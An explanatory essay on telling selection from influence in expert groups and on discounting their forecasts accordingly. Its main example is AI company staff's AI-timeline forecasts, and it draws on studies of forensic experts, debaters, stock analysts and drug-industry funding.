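# How much to discount experts who selected themselves and experts influenced by a sponsor

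## Two ways a group of experts comes to lean one way

People who cannot check a claim themselves usually rely on experts. Trusting experts is harder when the people who know most about a subject chose it because of what they already thought, or earn their living from one answer to it. Courts have this problem with hired expert witnesses, and medicine has it with drug studies that manufacturers pay for. A recent case is *AI timelines*, forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level, such as doing all tasks better than people. Staff at AI companies tend to give short timelines, and listeners have to decide how much to *discount* these forecasts, meaning how much less weight to give them than if they took them at face value.

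Suppose there are two panels of ten experts each, all of whom work at AI companies and forecast that AI will be able to do most jobs within five years. A poll would give the same result for both panels. Members of the first panel, the joiners, already expected this as students or academics and went to work at AI companies because of it. Members of the second, the converts, had no particular view when they were hired and began making this forecast afterwards.

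The joiners' agreement comes from *selection*: people who already hold a view are more likely to enter a group, stay in it or speak for it. The converts' agreement comes from *influence*: membership, pay, loyalty or pressure changes what a person believes or reports. (If a job merely puts good evidence in front of someone, and the evidence changes their mind, that is ordinary learning.)

Companies employ both experts who selected themselves and experts influenced by their sponsor. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew most of its early employees from the community of people worried about AI safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that many recruits came because the company was known for some responsible practice, according to *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Sukheja). This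 selects for concern about safety, not for a belief about when powerful AI will arrive. But someone who expects powerful AI in 2090 has little reason to build a career around its dangers now, so people with this concern probably also tend to expect powerful AI soon.

The company has since grown to more than 5,000 people and gone public, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reports that the share sale made hundreds of them millionaires. Anyone whose savings are in an AI company's shares has a motive to think AI will soon be worth a lot. That motive could influence their forecasts, though owning shares doesn't by itself show that anyone's forecast changed.

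Selection also affects who speaks and who stays at a lab. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews about AI risk with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the makers found people through their own contacts, and that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say. The makers acknowledge that the sample is not representative. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says in the series that he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risks.

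*Allegiance* is attachment to a side, theory or employer that biases judgment, with or without payment. A joiner can have it before joining the panel, and a convert can develop it while serving.

### Sincere people in both panels

Joiners and converts can each be sincere or insincere. A person is *sincere* when they report what they believe, whatever caused the belief. A convert who has spent two years among colleagues who all expect AI to take over most jobs may come to expect it wholeheartedly, and is then sincere in saying so. A joiner can be insincere about a view she held before she took the job. Suppose she has expected since graduate school that AI will do most jobs within five years, and still expects it, but tells a parliamentary committee "fifteen" because her employer is fighting a bill.

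The philosopher Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that interests can make an opinion less accurate "even if sincere". His example is an expert witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly, and whose reputation with them depends on a strong performance in the current trial. Showing that an expert is sincere therefore doesn't rule out bias. In the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind candidly invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her, but she could still be influenced.

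Hiring can also blur the line. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, describes an interview that all Anthropic candidates go through. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another wrote online that they had honestly answered "not happy", and that the interviewer did not seem to like it. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. People can pass a question like that because they have the conviction or because they are good at expressing it, and a later poll of the staff would mix the two groups.

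*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) gives evidence that a field can lean quite far one way even if everyone in it is honest. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and tested the drugs by whether patients died, which takes years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were enthusiasts and measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed a potential for deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and chaired the conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. In 1989 a large randomized trial found that the drugs sharply raised the odds of dying. Estimates of the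 deaths they had caused run to tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth used the same methods before and after industry funded him. Companies chose him because of what he already thought. Holman and Bruner then simulated communities of twenty researchers in which funding could not directly change anyone's beliefs. A company funded researchers whose methods favored the worse of two treatments, which let them run more trials and train more newcomers. As the funding grew, the communities settled on the better treatment less often. The effect disappeared when everyone started with the same method, because the company then had nothing to select. The model assumes that newcomers copy the methods of productive colleagues, so it doesn't show how common cases like Morganroth's are, but it does show that they can happen without anyone being corrupt.

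### What makes an opinion evidence

An opinion is evidence for a claim when the person would have been less likely to hold it if the claim were false. The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false.

If a dog barks nine times out of ten when somebody is at the door and three times out of ten when nobody is, a bark has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3. Multiplying the odds of a visitor before the bark by this ratio gives the odds afterwards, so odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) become 3 to 4 (about 43%). If the dog barks all day whether or not anybody is there, the ratio is 1 and a bark is no evidence of a visitor.

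Goldman treats an expert's belief in the same way. For a convert, we compare how often people in that job would come to accept the five-year forecast if AI really were about to do most jobs with how often they would if it were not. If pay and colleagues would persuade almost anyone in either case, the ratio of the two rates is close to 1, and even ten converts provide little evidence for the forecast. If the job persuades many people when AI is close to doing most jobs and few when it is far off, the converts' belief is still some evidence.

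The joiners formed their views outside the company, where they could have concluded otherwise, so each view was some evidence when it was formed. But if they were put on the panel because they held that view, all ten would agree whatever the truth about AI, so their unanimity is not evidence for the forecast. How much evidence each opinion still provides depends on how the panelists were chosen and from how many people.

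### When a second opinion adds something

Goldman's test for a second opinion starts from a guru with slavish followers. Let *H* be the claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts' believing it. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The left factor is what expert X's belief is worth alone, and the right factor is what Y adds. A blind follower believes whatever X believes, so both probabilities on the right are 1, the factor is 1, and Y adds nothing. Someone who copies X only 80% or 40% of the time also adds nothing, provided the rate is the same when X is right as when X is wrong. Y's opinion counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. That can happen because Y looked at the matter separately, or because Y went through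 X's reasons and would have caught a bad one.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that Goldman's formal case for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A copied opinion can carry information, at least through the choice of whom to copy. If an engineer looked over five companies, judged that one had the best record of being right, and has deferred to its leaders ever since, her deference is some evidence that those leaders are worth deferring to. In Goldman's terms, she no longer copies at the same rate whether they are right or wrong. So the formula still holds in this case, but whether someone is a "follower" is a poor basis for deciding who gets a zero.

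Experts can lack independence even if they never communicate. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of jurors who see more good in a defendant on sunny days. Their verdicts can move together without any discussion because the weather affects them all. Two opinions are independent in the relevant sense if, once you know the truth, learning one doesn't help you guess the other. The jurors' opinions fail this test, and so do those of ten joiners who never met but all read the same persuasive essay. An employer's influence is one of many such shared causes.

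### Three things called a discount

In an invented example, an investor consults the ten joiners, who forecast five years, and two academics with no ties to the companies, who forecast twenty. The plain average of the twelve forecasts is 7.5 years. The investor could discount the panel in three ways, and people often argue about "the discount" without saying which they mean.

- **Moving the forecast.** A group's *shift* is the average distance between its forecasts and those of an unselected, uninfluenced group with the same knowledge. If the investor thinks company staff run four years short, she reads their five as nine, and the average becomes about 10.8. The panel keeps its full say. This suits a lean of known size, like that of a builder whose estimates always come in 10% low.
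- **Lowering the weight.** Here the five stays a five, but each panel member counts for, say, a fifth of an academic. The average becomes 12.5. This suits opinions that would have been much the same whatever the truth, and a likelihood ratio of 1 would take the weight to zero.
- **Counting many as few.** The *effective number of opinions* is the number of fully independent opinions that would carry as much information as a correlated group. If the ten joiners all got their view from one essay and are worth two independent people, the average is again 12.5.

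The last two corrections give the same answer here, so they are easy to confuse, but their answers differ when the panel grows. With a hundred joiners at a fifth of a vote each, the average falls to about 6.4 years and the academics barely affect it. If the hundred still amount to two independent opinions, the average stays at 12.5. So if the real problem is copying and an investor responds by lowering each joiner's weight, anyone with a large enough staff can still dominate the average. One panel can need more than one of these corrections.

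### Leaning because they know more

The definition of shift has the awkward condition that the comparison group must have *the same knowledge*. Experts are supposed to differ from everyone else. Astronomers chose their field, trained in one another's departments and draw salaries from it, but a listener who discounted their agreed date for a solar eclipse for those reasons would be wrong. So a lean alone doesn't prove that experts are wrong. Goldman also uses an eclipse to show that a claim only experts can judge today can become one that anybody can check on the day. Predictions of long AI timelines can't be checked this way for years.

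A comparison group with the right knowledge and no selection is also hard to find. *Superforecasters*, people picked for an excellent record on short-range forecasting questions, are an obvious candidate, since picking people for accuracy is much better than picking them for a view. But a superforecaster who becomes convinced that AI is arriving fast may well leave to work on AI, which would leave the remaining superforecasters leaning towards later dates.

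Anthropic's own survey shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The staff figure comes from 1,334 people who answered an internal poll over four days in August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. That is roughly a quarter of the about 5,300 employees in the company's later share filing, which leaves room for *non-response bias*, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. If enthusiasts were more likely to answer, 91% is too high, but the bias would have to be enormous to produce the whole gap.

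TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* gives a reason to doubt that Anthropic's staff expect more of AI simply because they know more. About a quarter of both staff and the public think today's AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expect AI to do such research on its own by 2027, against 38% of the public. According to this argument, if privileged access explained the gap, the two groups should also differ about what AI can do now.

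Inside knowledge is a fair but not a strong explanation for the difference between the groups. People who watch one model replace another from the inside, and who see models before release, would learn mostly about the speed of improvement, which is exactly what the groups disagree about. The figures on use are more informative. US workers in computing, engineering and science expect AI to be able to do 33% of their own work by 2030, and those among them who use AI regularly say 40%. Anthropic's staff say 75%. Regular use is therefore associated with seven points of the 42-point gap, and even those seven may be partly selection, since enthusiasts take up new tools first. The other 35 could come from access to unreleased models, jobs that suit Claude unusually well, whom the company hires, or the value of its shares.

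## Finding out whether a lean comes from selection or from influence

The 35 unexplained points in Anthropic's survey may reflect whom the company hires or what happens to people after they arrive. Working out how much each contributes would require knowing what each employee would forecast today if they had never taken the job, which nobody can observe.

Call a person's forecast as a member of the group $Y_1$, and the forecast the same person would make now as an outsider $Y_0$. With $E$ standing for an average, the gap between members and outsiders has two parts:

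$$E[Y_1 \mid \text{in}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{out}] = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{in}] + \big(E[Y_0 \mid \text{in}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{out}]\big)$$

The term before the plus sign is the effect of membership, and the bracket after it is selection. In the example of the invented investor, staff forecast five years and academics twenty. If the same staff would have forecast eight years from outside, selection accounts for twelve of the fifteen years' difference and membership for three. If they would have forecast eighteen, membership accounts for thirteen. The effect of membership includes both influence and ordinary learning.

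Every test for telling selection from influence either estimates $Y_0$ or avoids the need for it, and most go wrong when the estimate is bad.

### Assigning sides at random

When people are assigned to sides at random, the average view on each side would have been the same without the assignment, apart from luck. Any gap that opens afterwards, beyond what luck would produce, is the effect of the assignment.

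When opposing psychologists in a court case assess the same offender with the same instrument, their scores tend to favor the side that hired them. That side may have influenced them, but lawyers also choose their experts, and some shop around for a favorable one. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, distinguishes among the "hired gun," the expert who unconsciously biases his testimony to be a good member of the team, and the outlier whose fringe views happen to suit the client.

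In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offender case files. They led some to believe that the defence had hired them and others that the prosecution had. Each expert scored the offenders on two common risk assessment instruments. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means that a random prosecution expert would give a higher score than a random defence expert about 73 times in 100, against 50 if the side made no difference. Murrie and colleagues attribute allegiance only to "some" experts.

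Nobody picked these experts for their views, so outliers can't explain the gap. It is harder to tell whether the experts knew they were slanting their scores. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers later sent participants the scores so they could compare them, and participants still did not see the bias in themselves. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist at the University of South Florida, says in the article that his colleagues "truly believe" that who hires them has no effect on their opinions. An expert who slanted scores knowingly would deny it too, so the denials are only weak evidence of sincerity.

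An experiment with competitive debaters gives better evidence, because the researchers paid people to be accurate. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments, where chance decides who argues for a motion and who argues against it. Debaters prepare for fifteen minutes without research, then debate for about an hour. The researchers questioned them at the start of the tournament, after each preparation period and after each debate. For a motion regretting the EU's introduction of freedom of movement, for example, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of UK respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone.

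Debaters could win a cash prize for these estimates. The chance of winning was

$$1 - \left(R - \frac{r}{100}\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the probability the debater reported, in percent, and $R$ is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Somebody who privately thinks a statement 50% likely wins 75% of the time by reporting 50. If she reports 70 to help her side, she wins 91% of the time when the statement is true and 51% when it is false, so by her own lights she can expect to win 71% of the time. Honest answers pay best.

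Before the debaters knew their motions or sides, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After fifteen minutes of preparation, they were 7 percentage points apart on the facts, with each side favouring the facts that helped it. They were also 6 points apart on how likely teams arguing their side were to win in other rooms. Both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation. Donations to charities linked to the motion barely differed before the debate, but a small gap appeared afterwards.

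Offering a prize of 50 euros instead of 5 did not shrink the gap between the two sides' beliefs about the facts. (The gap in confidence seems to have fallen from 9 points to 5, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.) If debaters had been misreporting their beliefs in the survey, the larger prize should have brought the sides closer together. Most of them were probably sincere and had persuaded themselves. Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to lopsided preparation, in which debaters think of more arguments for their own side and then fail to adjust for the imbalance.

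The gap between the sides overstates how far either side moved. In two of the tournaments, adjudicators who knew the motion but had no side to argue answered the same questions. They averaged 54.6 on the facts, and the two sides averaged 51.5 and 60.5, so the sides were about three and six points away from them. A discount based on the whole gap would be about twice as large as it should be.

An hour of hearing the other side didn't remove the bias. After the debate, debaters could name more opposing arguments (3.5 on average, up from 2.8), but the two sides were still 5 points apart on the facts and 8 points apart in confidence. The next day, four-fifths of the post-debate gap on the facts remained. The gap on the facts was smaller among more experienced debaters (4 points, compared with 10 among the rest), but the gap in confidence was the same.

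Knowing your role before you read the evidence seems to cause much of the bias. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which people were assigned the role of plaintiff or defendant in a made-up lawsuit, read the case materials and tried to settle. In one experiment with 160 people, the two sides differed by $17,710 (1.1 standard deviations) on what would be a fair settlement and by $14,527 (0.8 standard deviations) on what a judge would award. In another, 94 people read the same materials, some after learning their role and others before. Pairs who learned their roles first ended up about one standard deviation further apart, though a later replication found about half that effect. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively, that it causes negotiations to fail, and that training can reduce it.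 By the same reasoning, an employee's judgment of evidence about AI deserves more trust if she read that evidence before taking the job.

Laboratory studies probably exaggerate these effects. Schwardmann and colleagues found an average effect of 0.18 standard deviations over three measures, about a fifth of the 0.87 average in seven earlier experiments. They suggest that journals prefer large effects and that researchers who design laboratory experiments choose material that leaves plenty of room for bias.

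The size of a payment is a poor guide to how much it has influenced someone's beliefs. In a 1959 study by Festinger and Carlsmith, people were paid to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. Compared with people who got nothing, those who got $20 rated the task 0.4 points more interesting on a scale from −5 to 5, and those who got $1 rated it 1.8 points more interesting. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to say the task was enjoyable, while people who got $1 needed another reason and so came to believe it. Only 40 people were paid, and they weren't paid for accurate ratings. Still, a listener shouldn't assume that the best-paid employee's beliefs have moved furthest.

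These experiments show that honest people, including experienced professionals, lean towards a side assigned to them at random. None of the experiments lasted longer than a few days, and they don't give a figure to subtract from the forecasts of people with ten-year careers. Influence over a career could be much stronger, since an employee hears the same arguments every week from friends whose savings are in the same shares. The debating study supports this. Debaters also started out leaning towards facts that suited their politics, but many of them then had to argue against their own politics, and that gap shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4 over the debates. The gap between assigned sides, which the debates reinforced, persisted.

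Influence could also be weaker over a career. Most AI staff aren't advocates the way debaters are, experience did reduce the bias on facts, and colleagues inside a company argue with one another. Forecasters normally learn from being wrong, but long-range forecasts about AI give them very little chance to do so.

### Comparing what one person tells two audiences

Stock analysts are not assigned to companies at random. Analysts at brokerages publish both recommendations ("buy", "hold", "sell") and forecasts of company earnings, and their recommendations are too positive on average. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, used both to test whether analysts believe their own recommendations.

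Their test depends on recommendations and earnings forecasts having different audiences and different rewards. Small investors tend to take a recommendation at face value, while large investors correct for its optimism, so an inflated "buy" wins trades and does the analyst little harm. Company managers also like a "buy", but shortly before results come out they want low earnings forecasts, so that the company can announce it beat them. An analyst who shades their statements for advantage will therefore push recommendations up and forecasts down, while one who really is too optimistic, for whatever reason, will be too optimistic in both.

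Malmendier and Shanthikumar matched recommendations with earnings forecasts by the same analyst for the same share, using data from 1994 to 2002, and measured each against the consensus. They compared *affiliated* analysts, whose firm had underwritten the company's share issue, with the rest. Unaffiliated analysts who made more enthusiastic recommendations also made slightly higher forecasts, though the link could not be distinguished from zero. But among affiliated analysts, those with the most enthusiastic recommendations made the most pessimistic forecasts.

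Different kinds of people might work at underwriting firms, so the researchers repeated the test on analysts who were affiliated for some shares and unaffiliated for others at the same time. The same person still behaved differently depending on the tie, which is strong evidence for influence. Affiliated analysts also seem to have acted knowingly. Their forecasts agreed better with their next recommendation than with their current one, as if they had lowered their view and delayed telling small investors.

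Shading depends on the analyst as well as the tie. Analysts who had shaded their advice on a share did so again on that share 84% to 89% of the time, depending on the measure. For analysts who had not, the figure was 50% on one measure and 9% on the other. Shading also carried over to other shares, including ones where the analyst had no tie. An employer who wanted shaded advice could therefore get some of it by hiring analysts inclined to shade. Signs of shading were also common among unaffiliated analysts (44% to 76%), which makes them an imperfect control group. Academics who forecast AI could also be an imperfect control group if companies fund their research.

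If someone's two statements move in opposite directions, the person is shading at least one of them. If the statements move in the same direction, the person may still be shading one or both, because real beliefs may outweigh the shading. The test also can't show why a sincere optimist is optimistic. Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out that an affiliated analyst may have absorbed her bank's good opinion of a client, which is influence, or that her enthusiasm may have led the bank to seek the client, which is selection. Her two statements would match in either case.

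Applying the test to staff at AI companies requires two audiences who reward different answers. Investors like to hear that powerful AI is close, but legislators who hear the same thing may pass a law the company doesn't want. If an employee told a parliamentary committee that powerful AI was fifteen years away and told investors in the same month that it was five, she would reveal that she was adjusting her forecast to her audience. Staff forecasts could also be compared with the company's leases, debts and hiring plans, though a firm that signs a twenty-year lease may only be insuring itself against being wrong.

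The problem persists in finance. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) describes a tension between the optimistic recommendations analysts publish and the useful information they pass to fund managers through personal networks.

### Following the people who drop out

A group can also lean because dissenters go quiet. *Self-selection and analyst coverage* (McNichols and O'Brien, 1997) examined which shares analysts choose to write about, using data on 523 analysts, 3,774 companies and 129 brokerage firms. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997), analysts tended to start covering a share when they had favorable information about it and to drop it when that information turned bad. The last report on a dropped share therefore rarely contained the bad news.

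Suppose that many analysts estimate the value of a share, that their honest errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that everyone whose estimate is too low stops publishing. The average error of those who remain is

$$E[e \mid e > 0] = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

The published average is still far too high, even though nobody has distorted anything. The same arithmetic applies to a company whose staff leave when they stop believing in short timelines. Suppose the forecasts of everyone the company ever hired would average ten years, with a standard deviation of five. If everyone with a forecast above ten years has left, the forecasts of those who remain average about six years. Neel Nanda described this kind of exit when he spoke about when he would leave Google DeepMind, though his remark concerns a different belief.

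When experts select themselves by dropping out, the dropouts can be found. McNichols and O'Brien compared companies' return on equity, or profit relative to the shareholders' stake. It was higher for shares that analysts had just started covering than for those they had covered before. It was lower for shares that analysts had dropped, and lower still for shares that none of the analysts covered. A reader who counted how many analysts had quietly stopped covering a share would therefore have recovered some of the missing bad news. Similarly, a poll of current AI staff would be easier to interpret alongside the number who had left and what they expected when they left.

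Analysts also had reasons for optimism that look more like influence. The median time between upgrades of a share was 98 days, and between downgrades it was 127. McNichols suggests that good stories are easier to sell than bad ones, and that analysts want to stay on good terms with managers, who give them information and may bring their firm business. So clear evidence of selection in a group does not rule out influence.

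### Views before joining, views after leaving, and private choices

For most experts there is no lottery or file of paired statements, but an outsider can still look at what they forecast before taking the job, what they forecast after leaving it, and what they do with their own money and time.

A dated forecast from before the job is the most direct substitute for $Y_0$, but it becomes outdated. Suppose a researcher wrote in 2020 that AI would match people at all tasks in 2050. She then joined a lab, and in 2026 she says 2032. Her forecast has moved eighteen years, but everyone has seen a great deal of AI progress in that time. If outsiders who also said 2050 in 2020 now say 2040, public news accounts for ten of the eighteen years. The other eight come from influence or from things she learned at the lab. Comparing her with colleagues in payroll might help separate these, since they hold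 the same shares and eat lunch with the same people but don't work on unreleased models. If their forecasts also moved eight years more than the outsiders' did, first-hand knowledge is probably not the main reason, though researchers may have told them some of what they know.

These records can mislead. People who published a forecast in 2020 probably had stronger views than those who didn't. Someone who badly wants a job at a lab may begin to talk like its staff before applying, so a forecast from the month before joining may already reflect some influence. A forecast from before the first application would be safer. Asking staff what they used to think is worse. Schwardmann and colleagues cite work by Huffman and others showing that managers misremember feedback on their past performance in ways that keep them overconfident.

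If pay and colleagues keep a person's forecast short, it should lengthen after that person leaves. If it doesn't, selection or real learning becomes a more likely explanation. But former staff may still own shares, may have signed agreements that limit what they can say, or may have gone to a rival that benefits from the same forecast. Influence may also wear off slowly, as the debaters' answers on the second day suggest. The biggest difficulty is that people choose to leave. Someone who quits because she has decided that AI is overhyped will have a longer forecast than her former colleagues, and someone who quits in alarm may have a shorter one, but leaving didn't cause the difference in either case.

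Finance researchers have partly solved this problem by studying brokerages that close their research departments. The analysts stop covering shares for reasons unrelated to their opinion of any one company, so researchers can treat these exits as nearly random. At an AI company, the best leavers to study would be people who lost their jobs because a whole team closed. Comparing their forecasts a year later with those of similar staff who stayed would come close to an experiment.

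Acting on a belief at personal risk is evidence of sincerity. An employee who says that AI will do most jobs within five years, and who has turned down a secure post elsewhere for that reason, probably believes it. But people whom a sponsor has persuaded also act on their beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues list an experiment by Chen and Gesche in which some of the 99 participants received a commission for recommending a particular asset to others. These participants were also about 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves, although the commission had no bearing on whether it was a good choice. An adviser who has put her own savings into what she sells has shown that she believes in it, but the commission may have persuaded her.

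The timing of an action is better evidence of where a belief came from than the action itself. If someone gave up a tenured job to work on AI risk before any company had paid her, her belief didn't come from company pay. If she emptied her pension fund only after two years at a lab, the lab may have influenced her, or she may have learned something. Many actions are also hard to interpret. A person who expects AI to replace most workers soon might stop saving because money will matter less, or save everything because wages will disappear. Staff who sell shares after their company goes public may have lost faith in it, or may want to buy a house. Those who keep their shares may have no choice, since companies often restrict sales for a period after listing.

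The table shows how each test would distinguish selection from influence and what evidence is available for staff at AI companies. It also notes that the private tests give different results when influence has changed what people report but not what they believe.

| Test | If the lean comes from selection | If the lean comes from influence | AI company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No gap between people whom chance put on different sides | A gap in favor of the assigned side, as Murrie and colleagues and Schwardmann and colleagues found | Companies don't hire by lot. Applicants who only just missed an offer would be the nearest comparison group, and the companies know who they are. |
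| One person, two audiences | Both statements lean the same way | Statements diverge if only the reports have changed; they match if beliefs have changed | Public statements to investors and legislators exist. Someone would have to match them person by person. |
| Dropouts | People whose views moved away from the group's left or went quiet | Leavers' last forecasts resemble those of people who stayed | The Palisade interviews include former staff, but the makers found them through contacts. A fair test needs forecasts from everyone who left in a given period. |
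| Views before joining | Forecasts were already short | Forecasts shortened after joining, by more than those of comparable outsiders | Nolan reports that early Anthropic staff came largely from the AI safety community, which suggests selection but gives no dated forecasts. The company's August poll is a single reading. |
| Views after leaving | Forecasts stay short | Forecasts drift back towards outsiders' | Needed: forecasts from the same people before and after they left, especially people whose team closed. |
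| Costly private action | Costly choices began before the job | Costly choices began during the job, or never, if only the reports have changed | Anthropic's share listing created a large stake for hundreds of staff. Sales are hard to interpret without knowing who was free to sell. |

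## How much one opinion is worth when the expert was selected, paid or picked

Suppose a listener has run one of these tests and knows whether a company's staff lean one way because of selection or influence. She still has to decide how much one employee's opinion should change her own. The answer differs between the two cases, even if the staff agree with one another to the same degree in both.

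Suppose 1,000 people are qualified to judge the forecast that AI will be able to do most jobs within five years. If the forecast is correct, 600 of them believe it, and if it is wrong, 400 do. If a person picked at random from the 1,000 believes the forecast, that opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the person doubts it, the ratio is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67.

### When believers join and doubters stay away

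Now a company starts hiring. Believers join with probability 0.3 and doubters with probability 0.03, and nobody changes their mind after joining.

| | Forecast correct | Forecast wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers who join | 180 | 120 | 1.5 |
| Doubters who join | 12 | 18 | 0.67 |
| All staff | 192 | 138 | 1.39 |
| Share of staff who believe | 93.75% | 87.0% | 1.08 |
| Share of staff who doubt | 6.25% | 13.0% | 0.48 |

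Almost any employee a listener questions at the company will believe the forecast. Nearly as many employees would believe it if it were wrong, so one employee's belief has a likelihood ratio of only 1.08.

Independent opinions combine by multiplying their ratios, so the fair way to compare them is by the logarithms of those ratios. The logarithm of 1.08 is about 19% of the logarithm of 1.5, so a believing employee provides about 19% as much evidence as a random believer. It takes between five and six such employees to match one random believer.

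A doubting employee provides about 1.8 times as much evidence against the forecast, on a logarithmic scale, as a random doubter. Doubters make up 6% of the staff if the forecast is correct and 13% if it is wrong, a ratio of 0.48.

Suppose a panel of ten employees splits nine to one in favor of the forecast. Taken at face value, nine believers and one doubter would multiply the odds by about 26. With the correct ratios for staff, the odds are multiplied by 0.94. The panel is very slightly *against* the forecast, because a company that hires like this would have more than nine believers in ten if the forecast were correct. (Both figures assume that the ten made their mistakes independently, which colleagues rarely do.)

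The evidence missing from a believing employee's opinion is in who joined the company. The company has 192 staff if the forecast is correct and 138 if it is wrong, a ratio of 1.39. Multiplying that by 1.08, the ratio from an employee's belief alone, gives 1.5. So if a listener draws a name at random from the list of all 1,000 qualified people and gets a believing employee, that person's belief counts in full, because the chance of drawing such a person was 180 in 1,000 if the forecast is correct and 120 in 1,000 if it is wrong. A listener who found the same employee through the company should give the same opinion less weight, because anyone found that way would be an employee whether or not the forecast is correct.

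This works only if the company takes everyone who wants to join. If it fills 100 posts at random from its 192 or 138 applicants, it employs about 94 or 87 believers, and a believing employee counts for only 1.08 even when her name came from the full list. The missing evidence is in the number of applicants, which the company knows but outsiders usually don't.

The size of the loss depends on how many times more likely believers are to join. In general, if a share $p$ of qualified people believe a correct claim, a share $q$ believe a false one, and believers are $r$ times as likely as doubters to join, a believing employee's ratio is

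$$\frac{p}{q}\times\frac{qr+1-q}{pr+1-p}$$

With $r$ at 10, this gives the 1.08 above. If believers are three times as likely as nonbelievers to join, the ratio is 1.23, and a believing employee provides half the evidence of a random believer. If they are a hundred times as likely, the ratio is 1.01 and the share falls to about 2%. Selection removes a similar share of the evidence from better judges, but more remains. If 80% of qualified people believed a correct forecast and 20% a wrong one, a random believer would have a ratio of 4, and a believing employee would have a ratio of 1.37 after the same tenfold selection.

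### When pay changes the answers

A second company hires without regard to opinion, but its pay leads about 84% of its doubters to say they believe the forecast. If the forecast is correct, 93.75% of the staff say they believe it, the same share as in the first company. If it is wrong, 90.6% do.

A professed believer at this company has a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, so their opinion provides roughly 8% as much evidence as a random believer's. Someone there who still doubts has a ratio of 0.67, the same as a random doubter, because pay converted the same share of doubters whether the claim was true or false.

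When self-selected staff and staff influenced by pay look equally unanimous, the self-selected staff provide more evidence, both when they agree and when they dissent. The odds that an employee believes the forecast were 1.5 to 1 if it is correct and 0.67 to 1 if it is wrong. Self-selection multiplies both by ten, to 15 and 6.7, which are still 2.25 times apart. Pay changes some doubters' answers, and it changes more of them when the forecast is wrong because there are more doubters. The odds become 15 and 9.7, only about 1.6 times apart.

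This comparison has a weak point: it assumes that pay converts doubters equally often whether they are right or wrong. Suppose it converts 84% of them if the forecast is correct but only 70% if it is wrong, because doubters with better reasons hold out more often. A professed believer then has a ratio of 1.14, a third of the full evidence, and the paid group is more informative than the self-selected one. Many companies also combine self-selection with pay. If the first company converted half of its remaining doubters, a believing employee's ratio would fall from 1.08 to 1.04, and a doubting employee's would stay at 0.48.

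### Asking for a date

Influence can also do less damage than selection when experts give a number. Suppose pay makes every employee's forecast exactly four years earlier, and the listener knows this. She can add four years to each forecast to recover what the employee would have said without the pay. Pay did more damage to the yes-or-no answers because an employee who had honestly expected five years and one whom pay had moved from nine years to five both answered "yes", and no listener could tell them apart.

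If a company hires only people who expect AI to do most jobs before 2035, its staff will all give dates before 2035, whether the true date is 2033 or 2060. Subtracting a bias from their forecasts can't recover what the rejected people would have said. If honest forecasts follow a bell curve around the true date and a tenth of them fall before 2035, one employee's forecast provides about 17% as much information about the true date as a random expert's, so it takes about six employees to match one random expert.

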